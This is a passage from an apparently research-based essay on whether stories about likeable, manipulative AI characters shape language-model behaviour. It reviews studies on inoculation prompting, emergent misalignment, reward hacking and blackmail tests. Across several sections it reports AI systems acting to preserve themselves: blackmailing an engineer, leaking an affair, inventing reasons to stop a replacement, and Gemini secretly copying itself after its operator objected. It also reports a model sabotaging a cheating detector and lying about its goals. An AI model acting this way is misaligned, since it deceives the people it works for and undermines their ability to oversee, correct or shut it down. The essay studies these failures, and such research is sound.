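The researchers offer a different description. Let L_T(x) stand for the model's internal state just after an event T, such as an insult, has occurred in a text x, and let B be the behaviour that follows. Training on the stories teaches the model the pattern

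L_T(story) → B

The same behaviour then appears in a conversation,

L_T(conversation) → B

to the extent that the two internal states are similar. The state reflects what has happened so far, including how the character behaved before the insult, which is why helpful characters influence a helpful assistant. However, the researchers don't specify how to measure the similarity. The account therefore explains their results better than it predicts new ones.

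The two accounts are similar. A defender of persona selection could say that the model has learned something new about helpful people in general, and that this carries over to the Assistant because the Assistant is one of them. Marks and colleagues already accept that a model can learn about the Assistant from descriptions as well as from examples of its replies, as in the Pangolin experiment.

The two explanations do suggest different dangers, though. If training selects a whole character, an assistant that learned to lie like Pim should also share Pim's other traits, such as contempt for managers, and a test of its general character might detect them. If training connects a situation to a behaviour, an assistant could learn a single trick and otherwise be completely honest. The insulted helper looks more like the second case, since the models trained on it gave good advice to polite users.

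### What this predicts for Pim

Nobody has trained a model on stories like Pim's and measured the result, so the following is a prediction. A training set could contain 6,000 stories about an office program that gives everyone honest, useful help, except that in 100 of them a manager does something unfair and the program tells him a kind lie to put it right. This closely matches the design of the sabotage experiment, with unfairness in place of the insult. If the affinity effect holds here, an assistant trained on these stories would sometimes lie to managers who seemed unfair and would stay honest with everybody else. Lying might spread more easily than sabotage did, because the lie is meant to help someone.

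A version of Pim that manipulated the whole office from the first page would resemble the Assistant less, so each of its tricks should have less influence, much as the saboteur had less influence than the honest helper. The more restrained trickster would then be the worse influence. But a habitual schemer plays more tricks in each story, and 2,000 sabotage stories had a larger effect than 100, so the number of examples could make up for the weaker resemblance.

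Mike, the computer in Heinlein's novel, is closer to a friend than a helper by the time the revolt begins. *Story Imprinting* found that characters who worked through a problem as equals had less influence on the Assistant than characters who simply gave advice. So Mike should influence the Assistant less than Pim does, even though he is far more memorable.

Developers could also change the outcome unintentionally. Suppose a company tells its office assistant to be playful because its staff find the default version dull. The assistant would resemble comic characters more closely, and it might start to use tricks it had learned from them but never shown before. The reversal under the sarcastic system prompt supports this prediction. So does Lu and colleagues' finding that requests for a particular voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one, tended to move a model away from its usual Assistant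 persona.

However, playfulness is broader than sarcasm, and many playful characters are honest. A playful assistant might draw on a cheerful primary school teacher at least as much as on Pim. Lu and colleagues also limited the drift by keeping the model's activations close to the Assistant's normal range. This reduced harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training by nearly 60%, without making the models less capable. It might also make them less playful, and the company would probably notice that change sooner than it would notice lying.

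## Whether humour, approval or a fiction label changes what is learned

The admiring, menacing and flat accounts of Pim contain the same two lies. A model could learn the same lesson from all three, whatever the narrator's attitude, or it could learn from the narrator's approval in the admiring account that this sort of lie is acceptable.

Researchers have found evidence for both, but their experiments used false facts, insecure computer code and cheating at programming tasks, not charming AI characters.

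### Warnings that training ignores

In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn a falsehood from documents that plainly say it is false. They invented six false claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end stating that the content was false and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5, a large Chinese model, on each set of documents. They then asked each copy 50 questions about its claim and counted how often it answered as if the claim were true.

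That rate, averaged over the six claims, rose from 2.5% before training to 88.6% afterwards. Training on the same documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%, so the warnings made little difference. Repeating the warnings before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much. Yet when the researchers put the documents in the model's prompt instead of training on them, it accepted the claims only 15.3% of the time. The model could evidently interpret the warnings when they were in its prompt, but training on them didn't stop it from accepting the claims.

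Adding the true version of events to the documents, such as the name of the real winner, Noah Lyles, lowered the rate to 39.9%. Putting the denial into the sentence itself ("Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold") lowered it much further, to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested this way. The 7% came from documents saying that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. The model denied that he was one when asked openly, but still tended to write "dentist" when filling in a blank, probably because the name and the word had appeared together so often.

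Mayne and colleagues have a partial explanation. They trained a smaller Qwen model on documents that repeatedly rejected the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, while also training it to answer 150 questions without endorsing the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted new documents of this kind as well as a model trained without the questions. When the researchers removed the questions and continued training, the false belief soon returned. A model can therefore fit such documents without believing the claim, but ordinary training moves it back towards belief, for reasons that are not yet known.

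A narrator's attitude may still matter, because the warnings that failed were separate from the sentences that made the claim, while the denials that worked were part of them. Trickster stories seldom state approval separately. In the admiring account of Pim, the approval is in the description of events, where Harcourt "glowed" and the staff thank "good old Pim". *Story Imprinting* also found that models pick up preferences from narration alone. The flat account's weakness is that Pim's compliment is in one sentence and the statement that it was false is in another. "Pim lied to Mr Harcourt that his memo was excellent" might be safer. For the same reason, a moral about honesty at the end of a comedy may do little good if the rest of the story shows the lie working.

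All this extrapolates from facts to morals. A model might learn about a moral question, such as whether Pim should have lied, differently from a factual one, such as whether Sheeran won a medal.

### Calling it fiction

Labelling a document as fictional was just as ineffective at stopping the model from accepting its claims. Mayne and colleagues tested this label and three other qualifications, one of which gave the claim a 3% chance of being true. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claims 12.0% of the time on average before training and more than 97% of the time afterwards, whichever qualification the documents carried.

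Naming a novelist as a document's author may make models less likely to believe it, but the evidence from one informal follow-up, posted online, is very weak. In that experiment, a flat denial had little effect, while attributing the document to a known fiction author, or quoting an expert who called it false, significantly reduced belief. The proposed explanation was that models had met such framings before, whereas a bare "the document below is false" is unusual at the top of a page. But when a reader objected that the experiment used only one claim, the experimenter agreed that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing, since any mention of athletics or medals seemed to make a significant difference.

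Other readers of *Negation Neglect* asked why models don't think Harry Potter is real. One of the researchers replied that many documents describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, which makes the effect of any one label hard to isolate. The researcher also recalled an experiment that mixed documents supporting a claim with an equal number that denied it within the sentence. For the more outlandish claims, belief fell to nearly zero. In another informal trial, a model trained on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023 often dismissed the event as the plot of the film *San Andreas*.

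A model may learn that a story is fiction from what people write about it elsewhere. Decades of reviews identify Mike, the computer in Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, as a fictional character, but an obscure comic story on a fan site may have no reviews.

Mayne and colleagues also tested behaviour, using conversations they generated in which an assistant misbehaved. Each began with a warning that the model should not produce such responses. A small Qwen model trained on these conversations misbehaved about as often as one trained on them without the warnings, especially on questions close to the training examples. Not every model they tried did this, but a narrator's disapproval might likewise fail to stop some models from learning the behaviour.

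### Insecure code for a good reason

The main evidence that framing matters comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it malicious more generally. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answered a user's request for help with insecure code and didn't mention the security hole. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of malicious answers was about 50%. In one answer, the trained GPT-4o suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband.

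The researchers then trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for security holes for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. This model did not become broadly malicious, so the change in the requests must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model learns from the perceived intention behind the assistant's reply as well as from the reply itself, which fits the persona selection model.

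Pim's kind motive might work like the teacher's request. It explains the lies without making Pim malicious, so a model trained on the admiring account would have little reason to conclude that office assistants are malicious. The menacing account encourages that conclusion by hinting at what else the program could make Harcourt sign.

But a good reason may hide the damage instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) retested models trained on insecure code that had been requested for legitimate purposes, this time adding text to the test questions that resembled the training requests, such as a mention of preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 now gave malicious answers 7.1% of the time, and could reply to a question about gender roles that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o was hardly affected, at 0.3%. Models trained on secure code almost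 never gave malicious answers, with or without the added text. A model trained on stories about kind-hearted tricksters could likewise seem harmless until someone gave it a task that resembled those stories, such as one that read like the opening of an office comedy.

### Permission to cheat

Developers can use the same idea deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with an added instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, then remove the instruction when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and the broad malice almost disappeared. They suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model's general character.

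In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues applied this to cheating. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* describes how they first trained a model on ordinary text mixed with 1% synthetic documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as a command that makes failed tests look successful. They then rewarded it for success in real coding environments from Anthropic's training, where it could cheat in these ways. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to lie about its goals, cooperate with malicious people and attempt sabotage. When asked to write a program to detect cheating, it reasoned about how to weaken the program, and its versions were only 65% as effective as they should have been.

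A single line presenting the cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. In *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, the UK AI Security Institute later reproduced the experimental set-up. According to *Research note on negated reward hacking*, both groups found that cheating could lead to wider misbehaviour, though their results varied.

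A charming story's approval might stop a model from seeing itself as wicked, but the model might still learn the trick the story approves of. A model trained on menacing accounts of Pim might become hostile in ways that testers notice. If the accounts were admiring, the model might be pleasant, helpful and honest about nearly everything, but still lie to flatter vain managers.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because MacDiarmid and colleagues rewarded their model for cheating, so it is unsurprising that the cheating continued. Training on a story involves no such reward. For the trick to persist, the model would have to learn it from the story itself, or be rewarded for it later by people who like compliments.

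A model that is permitted to use a trick during training doesn't always keep using it afterwards, either. Tan and colleagues' models did keep writing insecure code after the instruction was removed, perhaps because the instruction was about malice in general and didn't mention code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, asked during training for the specific behaviour they wanted to prevent. In four settings, including rigged code and abusive replies on Reddit, this reduced that behaviour when they tested the model without the request.

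One of the four settings concerned sycophancy, which is close to what Pim does. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems where the user always proposed the right answer and the assistant praised them before solving the problem. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding a statement that the user was correct mostly prevented this. Asking the model to praise the user reduced the praise but mostly didn't stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers. The wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond".

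These results suggest that a model learns less from a trick it has been told to expect. In *Story Imprinting*, the user's requests for stories did not mention the distinctive trait, so they gave the model no warning that a helper would turn to sabotage. Had the user asked for a story about a vengeful adviser, the model might have learned less from it. Mayne and colleagues found support for this in an experiment they left out of their paper. When they described the false claim in the user's message, and did not train the model to predict that message, the model no longer came to believe the claim at all.

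Most stories in a pretraining corpus have no request before them. A blurb such as "a comic tale of a computer that fools its boss" might have a similar effect to a request, but only if it comes before the story and describes it accurately.

Inoculated behaviour can also return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the original instruction produced. This fits *Story Imprinting*'s explanation of its own results.

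### Approval written into the text

Unlike an inoculation prompt, which developers add for training and then remove, a narrator's approval is part of the text that the model learns to predict. In the closest test of approving text, *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) midtrained a model on data that included documents presenting cheating on tasks as acceptable, then rewarded the model for cheating.

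After training on the documents, the model described cheating favourably and was more approving of its own cheating. But it still became broadly misaligned once it had learned to cheat. An inoculation prompt in the same setting prevented this. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create new associations fairly predictably but do not easily overturn existing ones, such as the link between cheating and being a bad character.

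This seems to conflict with *Alignment midtraining for animals*, which credits documents of this kind with stopping the spread of bad behaviour in MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. The November 2025 account of that study is more cautious, reporting that documents with a neutral attitude to cheating still led to some misalignment, though less than others did. The difference may be due to how the researchers wrote the documents or trained the models, and Jose and Stastny limit their conclusion to the scales they tested.

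The result suggests that a model trained on trickster stories might learn to call Pim's lies charming without lying more often itself, since its opinions can change while much of its behaviour stays the same. But if it did start to lie, perhaps because users rewarded flattery, the stories might not stop it from becoming worse in other ways. Models have presumably been trained on a great deal of text that links lying with bad character, and a few thousand comedies may not outweigh it.

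O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success by creating a new association. They invented a word for a special mode in which an AI may misbehave for the sake of research. Their documents showed AIs giving dangerous advice in this mode, with notes that the AIs would behave properly outside it. The researchers then trained the model to give risky medical, financial and sporting advice while a system prompt placed it in the mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same system prompts but had not been trained on the documents. Its rate of broader misbehaviour was 17%, compared with 41% for the other model.

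So the attitude of training documents can affect what a model learns later, at least when they include a clear rule about where the behaviour belongs. Comedy has a similar rule, because readers accept tricks in a farce that they would resent at work. A model might therefore learn that Pim's lies belong only in comedies. In this experiment, however, prompts similar to those used in training brought the misbehaviour back even without the invented word. The method also did not work reliably in a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and an ordinary inoculation prompt did at least as well. Comedy is also a much less clear boundary than an invented word, because features of an office comedy, such as a vain manager, also occur in real offices.

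Explaining why a behaviour is right or wrong may matter less than one would expect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small OpenAI model the same five rules in three ways. One version gave no reasons, another said that the model's constitution assigned the rules, and the third derived most of them from American interests. When the researchers rewarded the models for breaking the rules, the reasons made little difference to how readily the models broke them. However, the paper cites an earlier study by Li and colleagues, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules as an excuse for breaking them. Pim's story offers such an excuse, because it seems to suggest that honesty doesn't apply to people who cancel holidays.

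### Humour

Approval and humour often go together in trickster stories, but a narrator can also admire a liar solemnly or make fun of one. Most of the evidence above concerns approval, and there is very little on humour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the three main sarcasm features they found in GPT-4o relate to acting consistently as a sarcastic character. Pim isn't a sarcastic character, since the jokes are all in the narration.

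Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some did so up to 90% of the time, while others never did. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought out the Hitler persona, so the wording these prompts shared with the inoculation prompt probably mattered more than the request for humour.

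Tan and colleagues also found some broad misalignment in models trained on harmless but unpopular tastes in art, music and books, including a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction about being a malicious assistant reduced it, which suggests that the models had associated these tastes with bad intent. A model might therefore learn more about a comic machine's character from its eccentricities than a human reader would expect. This is only a guess, because Tan and colleagues studied unusual preferences, not jokes.

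Humour also makes misbehaviour harder to score. One test that O'Brien and colleagues used has a separate category for satire, so that the grader doesn't mistake a joke for a sincere wish to do harm. That category is sensible, but a model that had learned manipulation from comedies might manipulate users through banter. A grader for such a model would have to check whether the user was deceived, whatever the tone of the message.

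### A long story in the prompt

All of these effects come from training, which changes the model permanently. A story in a prompt affects only the conversation that contains it, and a model may respond to it quite differently. Qwen3.5 mostly recognised that the documents were false when they were in its prompt, but learned their claims when it was trained on them.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, prompted ten models with a selection of 300 grim narratives before asking them questions from a standard test of moral judgement. A hundred of the narratives were based on real killings, and the rest concerned everyday wrongs such as deception, invasion of privacy and cruelty to vulnerable people. Average accuracy fell by between 12% and 31%. GPT-4.1-mini, for instance, dropped from 0.60 to 0.49 after reading about the killings. Some models stayed nearly as accurate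 as before, and a few became too strict, condemning ordinary behaviour.

The errors were most common in ambiguous cases and in questions about vulnerable people. Answers about plain dishonesty were comparatively stable. That is mildly reassuring about Pim's outright lies, but less so about Kritzer's AI, because its reordering of search results is harder to judge.

Yu and colleagues also compared first-person narratives with third-person versions that had the same meaning. The first-person versions had a stronger effect, by up to 18% in some settings. This is one of the few cases where researchers changed how a story was told but kept its events. On this evidence, Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please", in which the AI tells its own story, might influence a model more than an outsider's account of the same events.

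However, the study has a serious weakness in its main comparison, which used a prompt with no story as the baseline. Some of the drop may therefore come from the length of the prompt or the distraction of reading about murder. Cheerful stories of the same length would have been a better baseline and more relevant here, because none of the 300 narratives is comic or charming, and despair at human cruelty is very different from delight at a clever trick. The result also doesn't show what a model would learn from training on the stories, since their effect ends with the conversation.

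### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no study seems to have varied the charm of a manipulative AI character while keeping the plot fixed. *Story Imprinting* has the closest design. It uses separate prompts for dialogue and narration, which would let researchers change how Pim's story is told without changing what anyone says.

Researchers could keep Pim's messages and Harcourt's replies identical and vary only the narration, making it either funny or serious and either approving or disapproving. The four resulting sets of stories would separate the effect of humour from that of approval, which the admiring and menacing accounts don't do. A fifth set could have flat narration, and a sixth could use the honest version of Pim's story as a baseline. Each set would need thousands of stories with different programs, managers and grievances, so that the model couldn't just memorise one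 plot. Researchers should train several copies of the model on each set, because a single run can be misleading.

The researchers would then give the models real office tasks, with a calendar, an unreasonable manager and a chance to lie. Some prompts should look like the start of a comedy and others as dull as possible, since the work on conditional misalignment suggests that a model could lie only when the prompt resembles a comedy. The researchers should also ask the models to judge the logs of another program that lies to its manager, and check the models for unrelated misconduct such as sabotage.

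If models ignore attitude, all the sets with lies should make them lie about equally often. If approval works as permission, the approving sets should produce more lies, and humour might add to this or make no difference. If approval works like inoculation, the approving sets should produce less sabotage than the disapproving ones, but just as much flattery. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that the approving sets might also make models judge the other program's lies more leniently without making them more likely to lie themselves.

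Even with identical dialogue, a warm narrator may make Pim seem more helpful, and the affinity effect could then make the Assistant copy Pim more, whether or not the narrator approved of the lies. To rule this out, the disapproving narrator would also have to be fond of Pim while making it clear that Pim shouldn't have lied.

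## Whether the effect survives a large corpus and later training

Nearly all the experiments that changed a model's behaviour with stories used them in high concentration, and few followed this with post-training comparable to a commercial assistant's. In a real corpus, a trickster story is one document among billions. The last step of the argument holds only if what a model learns from such stories survives both this dilution and everything developers do afterwards.

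### A very small share

Nobody seems to have counted the trickster stories in a commercial corpus, but a rough sum shows the scale. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, averaging 5,000 words, and that a word takes up about 1.3 tokens:

10,000 stories × 5,000 words × 1.3 tokens = 65 million tokens

That is about 0.0004% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The documents that Geodesic Research added in its main pretraining experiment made up about 1% of the training text, a share over 2,000 times as large. If there are 100,000 stories rather than the guessed 10,000, Geodesic's share is still more than 200 times as large.

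Still, 65 million tokens is a lot in absolute terms. Anthropic made a model behave noticeably better with 14 million tokens of stories. But it trained the model on those stories in one block after pretraining, and *Story Imprinting* found a much weaker effect when its stories were mixed with ordinary text. Nobody knows how much of the effect would remain if the same stories were scattered over 15 trillion tokens.

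The whole corpus may also be the wrong thing to compare the stories with. A model doesn't learn a single overall rate of lying. It predicts each passage from what came before, so the relevant figure is closer to this:

P(lie | helpful AI, foolish boss) = texts in which such an AI lies to such a boss ÷ all texts about such an AI and such a boss

If a corpus contains 10,000 stories in which an AI tricks a foolish boss and 30,000 texts in which an AI deals honestly with one, a model that matches those frequencies would predict trickery one time in four. Another trillion tokens of recipes and football reports would not change that ratio. Real models would not match it exactly, because they also generalize from human secretaries, valets and civil servants, most of whom presumably tell their bosses the truth. But the ratio helps to explain how 100 sabotage stories among 6,000 could change GPT-4.1,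 since every story in that set about an insulted helper involved sabotage.

A corpus contains reviews, summaries and quotations of popular stories as well as the stories themselves. These retellings could affect a model more than reprints would, since Berglund and colleagues found that a model learned a chatbot's habit from 300 paraphrases of a description but not from 300 copies of it. But plot summaries usually describe the computer's deception of its owners explicitly, which removes most of the charm.

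Rare text can affect a model. The transcripts of a single research project apparently affected the early Claude 4 model, though those transcripts were about a model called Claude.

### The blackmail test

The best evidence on whether anything from pretraining survives in a finished commercial assistant comes from a blackmail test that did not involve charming portrayals of AI. In the first version, described by Fortune (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and gave it emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The scenario left it two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and in most runs it threatened to reveal the affair.

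Anthropic then tested sixteen models from several companies in similar scenarios. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed a fictional executive 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. These figures don't estimate how often models blackmail real people, and Anthropic says it has not seen this happen.

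Blackmail counts as manipulation under the definition used here because it exploits a weakness, but it is a crude kind. Kyle knows exactly what the AI is doing to him, whereas Mr Harcourt never finds out.

The similar rates across companies suggest a common cause. It could be the training data, since all these models learned from much the same internet, or the scenario itself, which pushed every model towards the same choice.

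In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues blamed Claude's misconduct mainly on gaps in safety training, rather than on misdirected rewards or a bad habit that spread from other training. These gaps left Claude to fall back on expectations it had formed in pretraining. When they put a smaller model through a scaled-down version of post-training that focused on alignment, its rate of misconduct fell slightly and soon levelled off. If this training had rewarded blackmail, the rate should have risen. Changing a model's expectations of AIs without changing its later training also improved its behaviour.

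This evidence is stronger against misdirected rewards as an explanation for misbehaviour than against a habit that spread. A training run that concentrates on alignment data provides little evidence about the effects of extensive training on mathematics and coding, which the AI Futures Project expects to cause most misbehaviour.

The best clue that the model was falling back on something is still the result of changing the AI's name. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, calling it either Claude or a randomly chosen name. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

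If giving a model another name does weaken the effect of its safety training, this matters for office software, because companies often sell an assistant under a name they choose. A model told it is Pim may be slightly less influenced by its safety training than one told it is Claude. The effect could be weaker in ordinary work than in a scenario about sabotage, but nobody has measured it in ordinary work.

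### Why gaps matter more than quantity

A toy calculation shows how a faint influence from pretraining could survive a great deal of later training. Treat post-training as a choice between two characters, an honest helper and a kind liar:

odds on the honest helper afterwards = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is how many times more likely the honest helper is than the kind liar to give one example answer in post-training. Suppose the odds on the honest helper start at 100 to 1 without trickster stories and 25 to 1 with them. Twenty answers that the honest helper is twice as likely to give would multiply the odds by about a million in either case, so the stories would no longer matter.

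But the two characters would answer most requests identically, such as a request to explain a spreadsheet formula, and for those examples L is 1. If post-training consisted entirely of such examples, even a million of them would leave the odds at 25 to 1, and the kind liar would appear about 4% of the time instead of 1%.

Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the formula makes the explanation based on gaps in post-training easier to understand, because chat contains very little that would distinguish a decent email agent from a blackmailing one. For trickster stories, the question is whether post-training includes enough cases where the Assistant tells the truth even though a white lie would please everybody.

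### Stories about better machines

Kutasov and colleagues tested their explanation by trying to change what the model fell back on. They gave a pretrained model Claude's constitution and had it write fiction about AIs that follow the constitution. They then trained another pretrained model on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on a general set of example conversations. They trained a comparison model on only the conversations. The stories were plainly fictional and were not about blackmail, yet the model trained on them misbehaved significantly less than the comparison model in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

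A second collection contained about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, in which AI characters showed good mental health. They set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, while the narration described their inner states. Many of the stories were simply about an awkward exchange with a user. Kutasov and colleagues added them to a larger set of documents about the constitution, in formats such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. The mixture reduced blackmail and other misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. A large set of documents that emphasized such stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

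This is about as close as published work comes to the opposite of a trickster story. The AI has its own Mr Harcourt to deal with, and it does so by staying composed and straightforward. If a few thousand stories like this can make a model less likely to blackmail somebody, it is reasonable to suspect that a few thousand about handling Harcourt with flattery could affect it too.

Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories produced the effect. They believe the emphasis on psychological health was important, but they allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. The difference matters for Pim, who is kind but not honest. If kindness produced the effect, training on Pim stories might lower a model's blackmail rate, since Pim would never threaten anyone, but also teach the model to tell white lies, which the blackmail test would not detect.

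Another of their results suggests that training has more effect when the assistant gives reasons for its behavior. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave in situations very similar to the tests. Its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A fictional trickster who justifies the trick, as first-person narrators tend to, might likewise influence a model more than one who just plays it. The comparison is loose because the examples were post-training conversations, not stories.

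### What lasts through reinforcement learning

To see whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model. They trained one only on general example conversations. They first trained the other three on documents about the constitution, then gave two of these higher-quality conversations, either about avoiding harm or about Claude's values. All four went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour. The versions that started out better stayed ahead throughout.

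So text in the style of pretraining documents can affect a model that has had at least some reinforcement learning, which agrees with what Geodesic Research and Hu and colleagues found in their own post-trained models. But this experiment tested the constitution documents, and Kutasov and colleagues do not report a separate experiment on stories alone.

This result is also a poor guide to the effect of stories about tricksters. Documents about a well-behaved Claude and later rewards for harmless behaviour both encourage good behaviour, so it isn't very surprising that the rewards didn't undo the documents' effect. A habit of deceiving managers learned from trickster stories would have to survive training that discourages it, unless the rewards happened to favour flattery.

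A small amount of well-chosen post-training can greatly reduce misconduct. The best dataset in *Teaching Claude Why* had only 3 million tokens. In it, a user asks for advice when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting around oversight, and the assistant gives a careful answer that fits the constitution. Training on it reduced misconduct to about 1%, roughly the same result as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. Pim's problem would suit such a dataset. A member of staff could ask how to get the August holiday back, and the assistant could suggest something better than a lie about head office. If trickster stories do leave a habit of manipulation, this kind of training would be an obvious remedy.

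Even so, some separation between the model and its character seems to remain. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product, still did this.

Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That score may slightly overstate how well the models behave outside tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, which withheld the full results of these tests because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the blackmail emails activated that model's internal representations of fake or suspicious content, and that misconduct sometimes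 increased when researchers suppressed such representations. In later work with the same model, suppressing its awareness of being tested raised the blackmail rate from zero to about 7%.

That 7% could reflect behavior learned in pretraining that safety training suppressed but did not remove. It could also be a side effect of interfering with the model's internals. Either way, a perfect score on a famous test is weak evidence that the behavior is completely gone.

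### From cure to cause

When Anthropic announced these results, it said it believed that the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiments didn't test whether such text was the cause. Good stories made the model behave better, but that doesn't show what caused the blackmail.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* accepts that models learn to predict characters and that this affects what they do, but it objects to singling out AI villains over human blackmailers. It also points out that practice in giving ethical advice was the most effective remedy and that stories helped less.

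A reader replied that the most effective fix for a tendency need not address its cause. Extra safety training could overpower a tendency that came from pretraining, so its success would be little evidence of where the tendency began. The reader thought the positive stories did provide some evidence, because they show that a model's expectations about AI affect its conduct even after ordinary post-training. Both have a point, since the results support the general idea that a model falls back on pretraining but don't establish which part of pretraining it falls back on.

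Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on extra stories about admirable AIs with one trained without them. They didn't test stories about AI villains or likeable AI cheats, so their results also can't show how the effects of those two kinds of story compare.

A smaller experiment would test part of this. *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes describing an AI that is about to be replaced, either in the dramatic language of science fiction or in plain language, then asking a model to write a story or realistically predict what would happen. If dramatic language led to more misconduct even in the realistic predictions, a pattern from fiction would be influencing the model's beliefs about the world. The same design would work for an office comedy, with jokes in place of drama. A model's answer about a hypothetical AI isn't proof of what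 the model itself would do, as the post acknowledges.

### A test that reads like a story

The pseudonymous essayist nostalgebraist, who wrote a long essay on the Assistant as a character, is a prominent critic of the blackmail test. A reader commenting on the same proposal summed up the criticism as "too story-like and fake". The emails contain little besides an affair and an imminent shutdown, so a model trained to continue text plausibly can predict the plot. On this view, the test mostly shows that a model will follow the plot of a thriller. More fundamentally, nostalgebraist complained that nobody had described a real situation the test was supposed to represent, which makes it hard to say what the blackmail would mean outside the test.

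nostalgebraist then did something useful and rewrote the scenario. In the new versions, a company was merely switching one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to an OpenAI model, and the staff behaved more professionally, apart from the executive with the affair. This should have weakened the pull of the plot. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in only 1 of 30 runs, but it often leaked the affair to other employees or invented technical reasons to stop the switch. It accepted the change without a fight only about half the time. nostalgebraist found these results more alarming than Anthropic's, and harder to explain as a model playing a dramatic role.

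The instructions had told the model to think about what its situation implied for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When that passage was removed from one of the rewritten versions, the model showed no signs of self-preservation in any of ten runs. Anthropic's original scenario still produced blackmail without the passage. These were informal trials with few runs, but they suggest that a single sentence can lead a model to play a role even when the rest of the prompt is dull. An instruction to keep the staff happy whatever it takes might have a similar effect on an AI office assistant.

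Even if the model did take the test for fiction, the behaviour would still be a problem. As The Next Web remarks, it makes no difference to Kyle whether the message in his inbox came from a real wish to survive or an imitation of one. Anthropic likewise doesn't want a model that will blackmail people whenever a situation resembles a story, since real situations in offices sometimes do. The criticism does limit what can be concluded about the cause. A scenario built like a thriller is a good place to look for the influence of thrillers, but a result obtained there may not apply to routine office work such as managing a calendar.

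### What agents still did in 2026

Claude has largely stopped blackmailing in tests, but other misconduct persists. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure found by searching simulated workplaces, where newer models acted as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with tools such as email and a file system. The researchers adjusted the scenarios until something interesting happened and usually ran them 20 times per model, so the reported rates show that a behaviour recurs but not how common it is.

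One failure does look like familiar science fiction, such as HAL resisting shutdown in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was told that its operator was shutting it down, it reasoned, "First, I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It copied its memory files to a public blog. When the operator objected, it took down the visible request for help and made a secret copy.

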